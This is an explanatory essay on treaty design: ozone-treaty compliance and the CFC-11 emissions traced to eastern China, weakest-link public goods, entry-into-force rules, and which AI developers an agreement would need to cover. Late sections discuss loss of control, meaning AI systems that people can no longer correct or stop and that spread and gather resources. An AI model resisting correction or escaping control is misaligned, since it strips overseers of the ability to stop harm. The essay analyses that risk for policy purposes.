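Russia was in breach again in 2009, when it exported 70 tonnes of HCFCs to a state that had not accepted the treaty's controls on them. Members decided in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* that no further action was needed, because Russia had since tightened its rules.

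### Smuggling and export licences

The limits on Russia's exports were partly a response to smuggling. After rich countries stopped making CFCs, millions of their people still owned refrigerators and car air conditioners that ran on them. Legal substitutes cost more, and developing countries could keep making CFCs until 2010. People in Miami said that for a time only cocaine had a higher street value than CFCs. The OECD repeats an estimate that smugglers moved 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, but does not explain where the figure comes from. If it is roughly right, the smuggling trade was larger than Russia's entire output in 1998.

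Smugglers could hide CFCs in legal trade. The treaty did not limit trade in recycled CFCs, so a dealer could label new CFCs as recycled. Smugglers could also declare that a cargo was only passing through a country, then sell it in that country.

In 1997 members agreed that every country must license its imports and exports of these chemicals. If one country licenses exports of 500 tonnes to another, which records only 300 tonnes arriving, the two governments can compare records and look for the missing 200 tonnes. However, exporters don't need the importing government's consent before a shipment leaves. Members also agreed that a country still making a chemical in breach of the treaty must stop exporting used and recycled supplies of it, except for destruction. This removed the easiest way to disguise new gas from countries like Russia, which was to pass it off as used or recycled.

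These rules made smuggling harder, but the campaign group EIA says it continues. They also do not cover gas that a factory sells within its own country.

### The slow decline of CFC-11

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for blowing bubbles into insulating foam. By the start of 2010, governments were reporting that their countries had stopped making it. Old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking it for decades, but with no new production, its concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year, and by 2013 it was instead falling more slowly.

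A monitoring station measures how much CFC-11 is in the air, not how much factories and old foam release. Scientists get from one to the other with a simple balance:

emissions in a year = gas destroyed that year + change in the total amount in the air

A CFC-11 molecule lasts about 52 years on average, so roughly 2 per cent of the gas breaks down each year, mostly in the stratosphere. If the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes, about 100,000 tonnes break down in a year. With no emissions, the total would fall by that amount. If it falls by only 50,000 tonnes, emissions were 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by 30,000 the next year, emissions have risen to 70,000 tonnes, even though the concentration is still going down.

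The amount of CFC-11 destroyed is hard to estimate because winds carry more of it up to the stratosphere in some years than in others. A shift in the winds can therefore look like a change in emissions, and in 2016 researchers were still unsure which they were seeing. The difference in readings between the hemispheres helped them decide, because air mixes slowly across the equator and new emissions in the north raise northern readings more than southern ones.

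In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, and his colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen and that someone was probably making the chemical again. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives later estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
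| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The world figures come from 13 remote stations. To find the source, researchers used stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to China to detect its polluted air. When a plume arrives, the CFC-11 reading jumps. Researchers then use a computer model of the winds to trace where that air had been over the previous days. From thousands of readings, they can calculate which pattern of emissions best fits the data. They traced the rise mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

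Emissions of two other chemicals suggested that the CFC-11 came from new production rather than from old foam leaking gas, perhaps in demolished buildings. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce CFC-12 along with it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013 and began to fall a year or two before those of CFC-11. Leaks from old foam would not explain the extra carbon tetrachloride.

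Eighteen Chinese companies told investigators from the campaign group EIA in 2018 that they used CFC-11 to make foam, and laboratory tests later confirmed the chemical in samples, according to EIA's *Major Climate Win*. Many of the companies said CFC-11 was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives.

The Chinese government then stepped up its checks. Between June and August 2019, its inspectors visited 656 firms in 11 provinces, caught 16 using CFC-11 and demolished one illegal plant that made it. Officials also installed equipment to track output at all 16 of the country's carbon tetrachloride producers. By the end of 2019, eastern China's emissions were no higher than before the rise.

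The timing only partly supports EIA's view that the crackdown caused the fall. The chemical evidence suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018, so some of it may have stopped before Montzka's team published, and certainly before the 2019 inspections. One demolished plant also seems too little to explain NOAA's estimate that products in eastern China held about 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013. Other plants had probably shut down or moved before inspectors arrived.

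Researchers never located the source of all the extra gas. World emissions rose by 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year, and eastern China's by 7,000 ± 4,000. The central figures leave about 6,000 tonnes a year unaccounted for, but the margins are wide enough that the true amount could be close to nothing or most of the rise. Too few stations were near enough to other industrial regions to show where the rest came from. Some illegal production may also have continued, because emissions in 2019 could still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what scientists would have expected without it.

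The damage to the ozone layer should be small if the drop in production lasts. NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5 per cent to atmospheric chlorine from long-lived gases. But nobody outside the trade knew about the new production for years, and foam made in that time will keep leaking.

The treaty's procedure was little help in finding CFC-11 that no government had reported. Once scientists found it, members quickly asked their expert panel for more information. According to EIA, they then spent much of 2018 and 2019 arguing over whether to pursue those responsible or improve the system for the future, and did not finish the discussion.

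### Other gases that do not match the figures

Carbon tetrachloride emissions continued after the illegal CFC-11 disappeared. In *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used about 12,000 air samples from two sites in Zhejiang province to estimate that the region emitted 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes a year. China reported using only about 120 tonnes in ways that release the gas. Weighted by harm to ozone, the estimated emissions were about as large as eastern China's unexpected CFC-11 emissions had been.

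The team also measured carbon tetrachloride in exhaust from 17 industries. Exhaust from makers of engines and heavy machinery had the highest levels, averaging about 71 times the normal level in the air. Nobody had identified these firms as a source before. But they may not have broken any rules, because the treaty allows carbon tetrachloride as a raw material and does not control it as an unwanted by-product or impurity.

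Emissions of HCFC-141b, which replaced CFC-11 in much of the foam industry, are even harder to explain. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (Western, Redington and colleagues, 2022), world emissions rose by about 3,000 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020 while reported production fell. The regions that could be monitored accounted for only about 30 per cent of the total and showed no clear rise. The increase could have come from an illegal plant or from more old refrigerators being scrapped.

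Three less common CFCs seem to come mostly from factories that make HFCs. Bourguet and Lickley (2024), in *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline*, estimated that one process for making HFCs caused about 90 per cent of CFC-113 emissions between 2015 and 2019. Making CFC-113 for use as a raw material is legal, but governments must report it. The reported amount fell after 2004, while the study's estimate of actual production more than doubled. The unreported production was probably in developing countries. It might still be legal, because a plant that makes a CFC and uses it up on the same site, as one step in a longer process, does not have to report it.

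The measurements in these cases may be good enough to detect a gas, but governments collect too little data on legal sources for anyone to work out how much is illegal. CFC-11 was simpler because governments had reported no production.

### When the forbidden act leaves no trace

Scientists could catch the CFC-11 producers because the gas lasts for decades and spreads around the world. Instruments in South Korea and Japan could measure it without China's government letting anyone in, and a producer who learned of the measurements could not get the gas back. Even choosing a chemical that nobody monitors may only delay discovery, because scientists can test stored air later. In 2011, scientists reconstructed the history of HCFC-141b in the atmosphere using air from Cape Grim in Tasmania that Australian researchers had stored between 1978 and 2009.

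Most forbidden activities leave much less evidence. A centrifuge plant can run for years without releasing anything a foreign station would detect, and Syria's hidden bombs sat in storage. Secretly training an AI model releases no telltale gas either. In such cases, inspectors have to look for something else the rule-breaker needs.

Regulators could detect rule-breaking producers by monitoring the raw materials they need. China's monitoring of carbon tetrachloride is useful because anyone making CFC-11 needs it and only 16 firms in the country produced it. Nuclear inspectors similarly track uranium and plutonium. Such monitoring works badly when the material has many suppliers or when a rule-breaker can also make it in secret.

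Violations can also be detected through people who know about them. The foam makers could hardly keep their use of CFC-11 secret from their suppliers, and some foam makers told the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) about it when asked. Taiwan's nuclear weapons work stopped after an insider informed the CIA. A product with hundreds of customers is easier to detect this way than a weapon, and an informant in a closed military programme takes a far greater risk than a foam salesman.

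Without such leads, inspectors need the right to enter a building before anyone can prove a violation there. The ozone treaty does not give them that right, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention does, through challenge inspections.

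## How many outsiders a regime can tolerate, and where AI developers fit

The ozone treaty worked despite smugglers, hidden factories in China and Russia's five-year delay. Each extra tonne of CFCs did a little more damage but did not cancel the cuts that everyone else had made. Some other risks leave less room for violations. How many outsiders and cheats a treaty can tolerate depends largely on how the effects of different countries' actions combine.

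### Three ways that separate acts add up

Economists sort these cases by simple formulas for how individual efforts combine into a public good, something everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compared three of these formulas.

- Sum: the total is everyone's effort added together.
- Weakest link: the total is the smallest single effort.
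- Best effort, which Hirshleifer called "best shot": the total is the largest single effort.

Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 9 and 1. The sum is 19, the weakest link is 1 and the best effort is 9. If the third country stops, the sum falls only to 18 and the best effort stays at 9, but the weakest link falls to zero.

Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each resident owns a slice of land and builds the sea wall along its coast. A flood comes in over the lowest wall, so any one resident who builds too low puts everyone at risk, however high the other walls are.

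Hirshleifer concluded that people would neglect a weakest-link good less than one that depends on everyone's total contribution, and would neglect a best-effort good more. An islander who lets his wall sink floods his own house too, so he cannot free-ride, whereas with a best-effort good everyone can wait for somebody else. The result assumes that every islander wants a dry house and can afford a wall, so it is less reassuring about a government that doesn't fear the risk or cannot pay.

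Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods, *Why Cooperate?*, gives each type of good a chapter. Anomaly's review (2009) describes the types as a spectrum based on how many countries must take part. It runs from goods that a single country can supply, such as a system for deflecting an asteroid, to goods that need every country, such as wiping out a disease. Protecting the ozone layer and the climate falls in between, because it needs most countries but can succeed without small ones such as Monaco and Montenegro.

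Actors limit a danger through restraint, so a weakest-link risk is one whose size depends on the least careful actor, however careful the others are.

### Ozone, smallpox and weapons

Ozone loss depends on total emissions worldwide, so the 24 countries still outside the treaty in 1997 hardly mattered. The treaty gave developing countries extra time to comply if they kept their use of the chemicals below 0.3 kilograms per person a year. Even at that limit, the 120 million people in the 24 countries would have used 36,000 tonnes a year, about 3 per cent of what the main users consumed in 1986.

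An outsider's share can grow, though. By 1994, according to the OECD study, fast-growing China was using 90,900 tonnes, more than the European Union and Japan together, so a treaty without China would have left a large amount of use uncovered.

Restraint by the biggest user alone would have done little more than delay ozone loss. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated how much ozone the world would lose under different policies. Barrett reproduces its figures in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

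| Policy | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50.0% |
| Only the United States follows the Protocol | 10.3% | 49.0% |
| Countries follow the Protocol together | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Acting alone was still worthwhile for the United States, with estimated benefits 65 times the cost. But by 2100, growth in other countries' emissions would have offset almost all of the gain.

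Smallpox was different because the aim was to eradicate it. A country that kept the disease could reinfect all the others, which *Rethinking malaria* calls "ping-pong smallpox". Barrett puts the benefit of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, for about $100 million in one-time foreign aid. The poor countries that still had smallpox paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. Yet the campaign nearly failed. Donors gave grudgingly even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa, and success may have depended on a break in Sudan's civil war.

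The last countries with smallpox were not holdouts in the usual sense. Barrett argues that the last country to eliminate the disease has a strong reason to finish, because it can then stop vaccinating. Some of these countries lacked the means to do so. Threats would be useless against a weakest-link problem of this kind, which calls for doctors and money.

Smallpox also shows that countries can sometimes protect themselves from a weakest link. Eradication needed every country, but rich countries had eliminated the disease at home before the campaign began. Because the vaccine worked, they could stay protected by vaccinating their own people while the disease persisted abroad. This cost the United States roughly $150 million a year.

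Nuclear and chemical weapons fit neither pattern well. The four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT have about 4 per cent of the world's warheads, but they matter more than that share, because one North Korean bomb could destroy a city and no cut in the American arsenal would prevent that. Still, North Korea's bomb has not made the restraint of Japan or Brazil worthless, whereas one infected country would have ruined an eradication campaign.

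*Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) studies such intermediate cases, which economists call "weaker links". The least careful actors affect the result more than the others do, but don't determine it alone. One way to model this is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that small numbers pull down sharply. For efforts of 9, 9 and 1, it is about 2.5. If a careful country raises its effort from 9 to 10, the mean hardly rises, but if the careless one goes from 1 to 2, it rises to about 4.2. A regime facing such a risk should focus mostly on the worst performers, though it still gains something when the others improve.

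Chemical weapons mainly harm people near where they are used. Assad's sarin was a catastrophe for Ghouta but did no physical harm to Jordan or Turkey, so other governments could tolerate a few states outside the treaty. The trade in weapons know-how is much closer to a case where one willing seller is enough to defeat the controls. Dozens of suppliers refused to sell Libya a centrifuge plant, but A. Q. Khan's network offered one.

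### Who must ratify before a treaty starts

Negotiators have to guess which kind of risk they face when they write a treaty's entry-into-force rule. The rule can require ratification by a minimum number of states or by specific states named in the treaty.

| Treaty | What it needed | In force | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | March 1970 | Any of the three named states |
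| Montreal Protocol | 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | January 1989 | Nobody |
| CWC | Any 65 states | April 1997 | Nobody |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate | 55 countries, including industrial ones with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions | February 2005 | Russia, after the United States refused |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states on a list | Not in force | Any of the 44 |

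The ozone treaty's rule for entering into force suited a problem that depends on total use. It required a minimum share of world consumption as well as a minimum number of countries, so many small users could not bring the treaty into force alone. On the OECD's figures for 1986, the United States and the European Community together accounted for at most 62 per cent of world consumption, which was less than the required share, so they needed another large user, such as Japan. The treaty could also have entered into force without the United States, but only if practically every other significant user had joined.

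A rule based on shares can still give one country a veto. Once the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not reach its 55 per cent threshold without Russia. Russia ratified only in late 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and many observers took this for a trade. The threshold was low enough for the treaty to come into force without the United States, but Barrett thought it would then make no material difference to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere.

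The test ban went to the other extreme by letting any one of 44 listed states block it. Under Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after every listed state has ratified, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains. The 44 are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints the treaty's first article, which forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and still marks the treaty "not in force".

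Several of the recognised nuclear powers had insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel, because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. India objected strongly to having its ratification made a condition and blocked the consensus that the negotiating conference in Geneva needed. Supporters then took the text, with the list still in it, to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

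According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 188 states have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 have ratified it, including 35 of the 44 that must ratify before it can take effect. Of the other nine, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, which raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine, as Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* notes. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* announced a ratification that did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not one of the 44.

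Several of the missing states are waiting for one another, as they do over limits on their arsenals. Member governments regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the states they still needed, in a joint declaration that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published 29 years after the treaty opened for signature.

The negotiators applied a weakest-link rule to nuclear testing, which was not really a weakest-link problem, because an Indian test does not make it pointless for Russia to refrain. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested, fewer than a dozen times in all, compared with some 2,000 tests in the fifty years before. The treaty's supporters have also built more than 90 per cent of its 337 planned monitoring facilities without waiting for it to take effect. However, they cannot demand an on-site inspection until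 it does.

If the test ban had required ratification by any 65 states, as the CWC did, it would have been in force for more than twenty years. It still would not have bound the United States or China. But inspectors could have visited a suspicious site in a member state, and the last few holdouts would have been outside a working treaty rather than blocking it.

Relying on restraint alone may be growing more dangerous. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that a new nuclear test could prompt others. If she is right, the danger from one country's test extends beyond its own fallout, which makes testing a weaker-link risk after all.

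### The argument for covering every AI developer

For AI, the number of states outside an agreement matters less than what their developers can do. South Sudan's absence, for example, would be harmless. The difficult cases are frontier developers (organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability) and the developers close behind them.

Some people think an agreement must reach every developer able to build a dangerous system. Their argument treats AI as a weakest-link risk, and it has four premises:

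1. A single AI system could do harm across the whole world.
2. Many organisations could build such a system, or get hold of one.
3. Developers who trail the leaders soon reach the same level.
4. No country's defences would reliably stop the harm.

If all four are true, a single developer outside the agreement is enough for a disaster, and restraint by everyone else only changes who causes it and when. But the argument depends on all four premises. If only a few could build the system, an agreement could cover all of them. If followers needed thirty years to catch up, governments could use that time. If defences held, careful countries could tolerate careless ones, as they did with smallpox.

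Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, holds the strongest version of the weakest-link view. In a 2023 essay in Time, he wrote that a moratorium on large training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armies. His 2025 book with Nate Soares makes the weakest-link claim in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

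*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals and found milder reasons for going beyond national law. AI harms "cannot be contained within jurisdictional boundaries", and without cooperation, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. These reasons support covering every country that has a dangerous developer, but they don't require covering every start-up. Most of the proposals reviewed would not regulate small models.

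### The argument for covering only the leaders

The opposing argument is that only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, so dangerous new abilities should appear there first. If those organisations test their models and report what they find, governments and companies can prepare before the same abilities reach people who accept no rules.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that as training becomes more efficient, more people can afford any given AI capability, but the biggest spenders can also reach new capabilities first. They therefore want the biggest spenders to share information and check for new risks, while governments prepare for "a world where dangerous AI capabilities are widely available".

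Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a similar case in 2025. She called the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". She would rather use it to strengthen society's defences than try to stop the spread permanently, which she thinks would require intrusive control over ordinary computing.

Neither Toner nor Pilz and his colleagues claim that outsiders will stay behind. They accept much of the third premise, and their hope depends on rejecting the fourth. So the two camps disagree more about whether anyone can do something useful with the delay than about how quickly AI spreads.

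### Could one system do global harm?

No AI system has caused a worldwide catastrophe, so the first premise rests on forecasts and tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely a loss of human control is and how soon it could happen, though some think it could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

The tests are informative but hard to interpret. Luca Righetti argues that a model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably no help to a would-be bioterrorist, but one that answers them well might still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. He suggests designing tests whose results would settle the matter for a policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether novices do better with the model's help. Even good tests cannot cover every way a system might do harm.

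Software may be more dangerous than an ordinary factory because it can be scaled up much faster. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFCs cannot make a million tonnes next week, but someone with one copy of an AI model can run as many copies as the available computers allow. A single source could therefore cause widespread harm, although this does not show that any particular system is capable of it.

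### How many could build it?

The cost evidence supports both camps, because building a leading model has become more expensive while catching up to a given level of ability has become cheaper. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Also in 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language ability about every eight months, with a margin of error from about five months to fourteen.

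A worked example shows what happens if both trends continue. It starts with a model that costs $1 billion to train and leaves out any fall in chip prices.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Cost of leading the field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $125 million | $5.8 billion |
| 4 | $16 million | $33 billion |
| 6 | $2 million | $191 billion |

Either trend could easily change, and the last figure in the right-hand column may be more than anyone will pay. Still, the table shows how "few can afford it" and "many can afford it" can both be true. If the danger comes from one developer being ahead of the rest, for example in a military contest, covering the leaders is enough. But if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the number of developers to cover grows every year.

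The number of developers an AI agreement has to cover depends on how much computing power brings them under its controls. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set this threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. One chip of the kind that AI firms bought in 2023 does very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so it would reach the lowest threshold in about a month, for some $1,400 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A graduate student with a modest grant could afford that. Reaching the highest threshold would take ten thousand times as much computing and cost about $14 million, which is within reach of companies and well-funded laboratories. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

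A published training cost can make catching up look easier than it is. The Chinese company DeepSeek valued the chip time used to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Followers also save money by learning from the leaders' published research, and sometimes by training on answers from the leaders' models, a technique called distillation. A group with $5.6 million and none of these advantages could not have built V3.

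Many outsiders would never need to train a model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of running a model at a given level of performance had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. For people who only want to use a dangerous ability, the second premise could be true even if only one organisation could build the model, as long as that organisation published it.

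### How soon do followers catch up?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, down from about a year in its late 2024 estimate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. These figures strongly support the third premise, with some qualifications.

These figures compare published models. A leading developer may use a model privately for months before releasing it, so the gap could be much longer if measured from when the ability first existed. Followers also have an incentive to train for well-known tests, which can make them look closer to the leaders than they would be on unfamiliar work. The cyber figure is useful partly because it comes from tests of a dangerous skill, where the gap matters most.

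The developers only months behind the leaders are also few. They are mostly large companies with thousands of chips and experienced staff, so the short gap is better evidence of how fast they move than of how many others could join them. An agreement covering the leaders and these developers might have to include only a dozen or two organisations.

Four to seven months is very short for diplomacy. After signature, the Montreal Protocol took more than 15 months to enter into force, the NPT took 20 months and the CWC took over four years, and each had already taken years to negotiate. Governments that waited to negotiate until a leading model showed a dangerous ability would almost certainly finish after the followers had it too.

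Rules that cover only the leaders can also use up the lead they depend on. Suppose the leaders are four months ahead and agree to stop for a year. If the followers keep going at their old speed, they catch up after four months and end the year eight months ahead. This is leakage again, but here the frontier itself moves to developers outside the agreement. The followers might well slow down without new models to copy, but nobody knows by how much. Testing and reporting duties carry less of this risk than a pause because they delay the leaders less.

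### Do defences hold?

The fourth premise is the hardest to judge because defences differ so much between harms, and people may not use a defence even when one exists.

In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows that the American National Security Agency had known about and exploited. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. In May someone used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, which denied it. Computers with Microsoft's March fix were safe from the attack.

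WannaCry is evidence for both camps. The warning and the patch made a large difference to those who acted on them, which is what Toner's buffer is meant to achieve. But the tool came from one of the most capable organisations in the field, which had failed to keep it secret, and two months were not enough for thousands of hospitals and firms to update their machines. An agreement among the leaders needs rules against theft as well as rules on training, or outsiders may get the leaders' systems without any delay.

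Biological defences are slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine against it that December. Nearly eleven months was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, but it was still longer than the estimated lag between leading and open models. A warning from a leading developer would help most if governments used that lag to prepare defences that work against many diseases, such as better masks, indoor air filters and early detection.

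Barrett treats protection from bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, because germs released in one country threaten all the others. He expects each government to spend too little on prevention, since most of the benefit goes abroad and it can't count on other governments to do their part. He expects governments to spend more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccine. If they respond to AI the same way, rich countries will end up better defended than poor ones, and the outsiders will be no more careful than before.

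### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The premises are easier to assess one kind of harm at a time. Scholefield and colleagues distinguish malicious use from malfunction and count loss of control as a form of malfunction. Loss of control should be considered separately here because preventing it requires much wider coverage than preventing ordinary accidents.

Misuse means that a person or a government deliberately does harm with a working system. Much of this harm is cumulative, like pollution, so an agreement that kept the best fraud tools from half of the criminals who want them would still reduce fraud. But if a model could give a small group real help in starting a pandemic, one careless release would be enough to create that danger. A regime to prevent this would have to cover everyone able to release a model above the dangerous level, and to cover more developers as the cost of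 reaching that level fell. Starting with the leading developers would still be worthwhile, because they would reach the dangerous level first and could tell others where it is.

AI accidents, such as errors by a medical system or an automated trading program, mostly hurt the system's users and the people around them. Governments therefore have reason to require care whatever other countries do, so a treaty can tolerate many outsiders. The exceptions are failures that cross borders, for instance through financial markets or widely installed software. For these, it makes sense to cover the most widely used systems first, which may not be the most capable.

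Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that is acting against their wishes. If such a system could spread and gather resources, it would be equally dangerous whether an obscure or a famous laboratory built it. This danger is the best argument for a regime that covers everyone who could build one. It is also a reason to start with the leading developers, because Yudkowsky thinks they are likely to reach the fatal level of capability first. In the short run, outsiders become the main threat only if the leaders stop.

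A method for keeping advanced systems under control, if somebody finds one, would be a best-effort good, like the polio vaccines that American researchers developed with charitable money and the whole world then used. Getting developers to use it would be a weakest-link problem, because the method would not protect against a developer who ignored it. Leaders who want to reduce this risk would have a strong reason to give the method away and to make it quick and easy enough that even a developer in a hurry would use it.

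These differences affect how an AI treaty should take effect. Requiring every country with an AI industry to ratify would repeat the test ban's mistake of giving each one a veto. A rule based on shares of computing power would be closer to the ozone treaty's. Pilz and others surveyed large AI computing clusters in 2025 and found about 75 per cent of the capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though their data covered at most perhaps a fifth of the world's total. With those shares, the United States could satisfy a two-thirds rule by itself, and only a threshold above 85 per cent would prevent the treaty from taking effect without China. That threshold would give both countries a veto, but they are the two whose absence would do the most damage.

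The negotiators would also need to keep the list of covered developers up to date. The test ban still depends on a list of countries that had reactors in the 1990s. A list of leading AI developers drawn up at the start of 2023 would have left out DeepSeek and xAI, because neither company existed yet.

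## Ways to bind or contain AI developers who refuse

A developer on a treaty's list may still refuse to comply. If its government supports the rules, that government can enforce them through fines, courts and police. If the government also refuses, other states are left with the older methods of closing markets, withholding supplies, offering payment, making threats and monitoring. Each has a counterpart in AI, though several have not been put into practice.

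### When the firm refuses but its government does not

The European Union has gone further than the United States in binding AI developers by law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

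Unlike a treaty, which doesn't bind states that refuse to sign it, a law binds firms without their consent. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. It lost a simple way to show that it complied with the Act, but its legal duties stayed the same.

The European Commission's power over a foreign developer depends on the developer wanting European customers. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its image-reading models from Europe, citing uncertainty about the rules. A firm that stays out of the European market altogether has no obligations to the Commission, even if its model helps someone start a pandemic that reaches Europe.

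American states have passed weaker laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest of these companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Both laws make it harder for a company to hide a danger, but neither requires it to get a licence before training a model. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

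A willing government could do much more to bind developers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They note that Congress passed laws requiring American companies to comply with both the ozone treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that the government could take over privately owned AI chips if it paid fair compensation. The obstacle to binding an American developer is therefore mostly political.

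### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary promise instead. On 29 September 2026 the president and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia.

According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company under the accord should have internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

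Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then wrote the text. So even terms reportedly drafted by one of the companies did not get all of them to sign. Microsoft and Amazon, which faced no penalty for not signing, matter because both develop models and rent computing power to other developers.

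Trump mentioned a committee to oversee the industry, but The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* noted that nobody knew who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force. About six weeks after signing, Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over a dispute about chips reaching China. His successor is free to drop the promise. That same month the administration issued binding rules on AI chips abroad, so it was willing to compel companies when it saw a Chinese threat.

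### Import bans on uncertified AI

The closest AI counterpart to the ozone treaty's trade ban is a proposal from Trager et al. (2023). States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, not firms or individual projects. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators meet agreed standards of oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified ones.

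If the organisation judged countries, it would not have to inspect every developer. Governments would also have a reason to discipline their own companies, since all of a country's exporters could lose their markets if its regulator were lax. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, a country would have to enforce the trade restrictions to earn its certificate. Each new member would therefore close another market to outsiders, much as in Barrett's tipping model.

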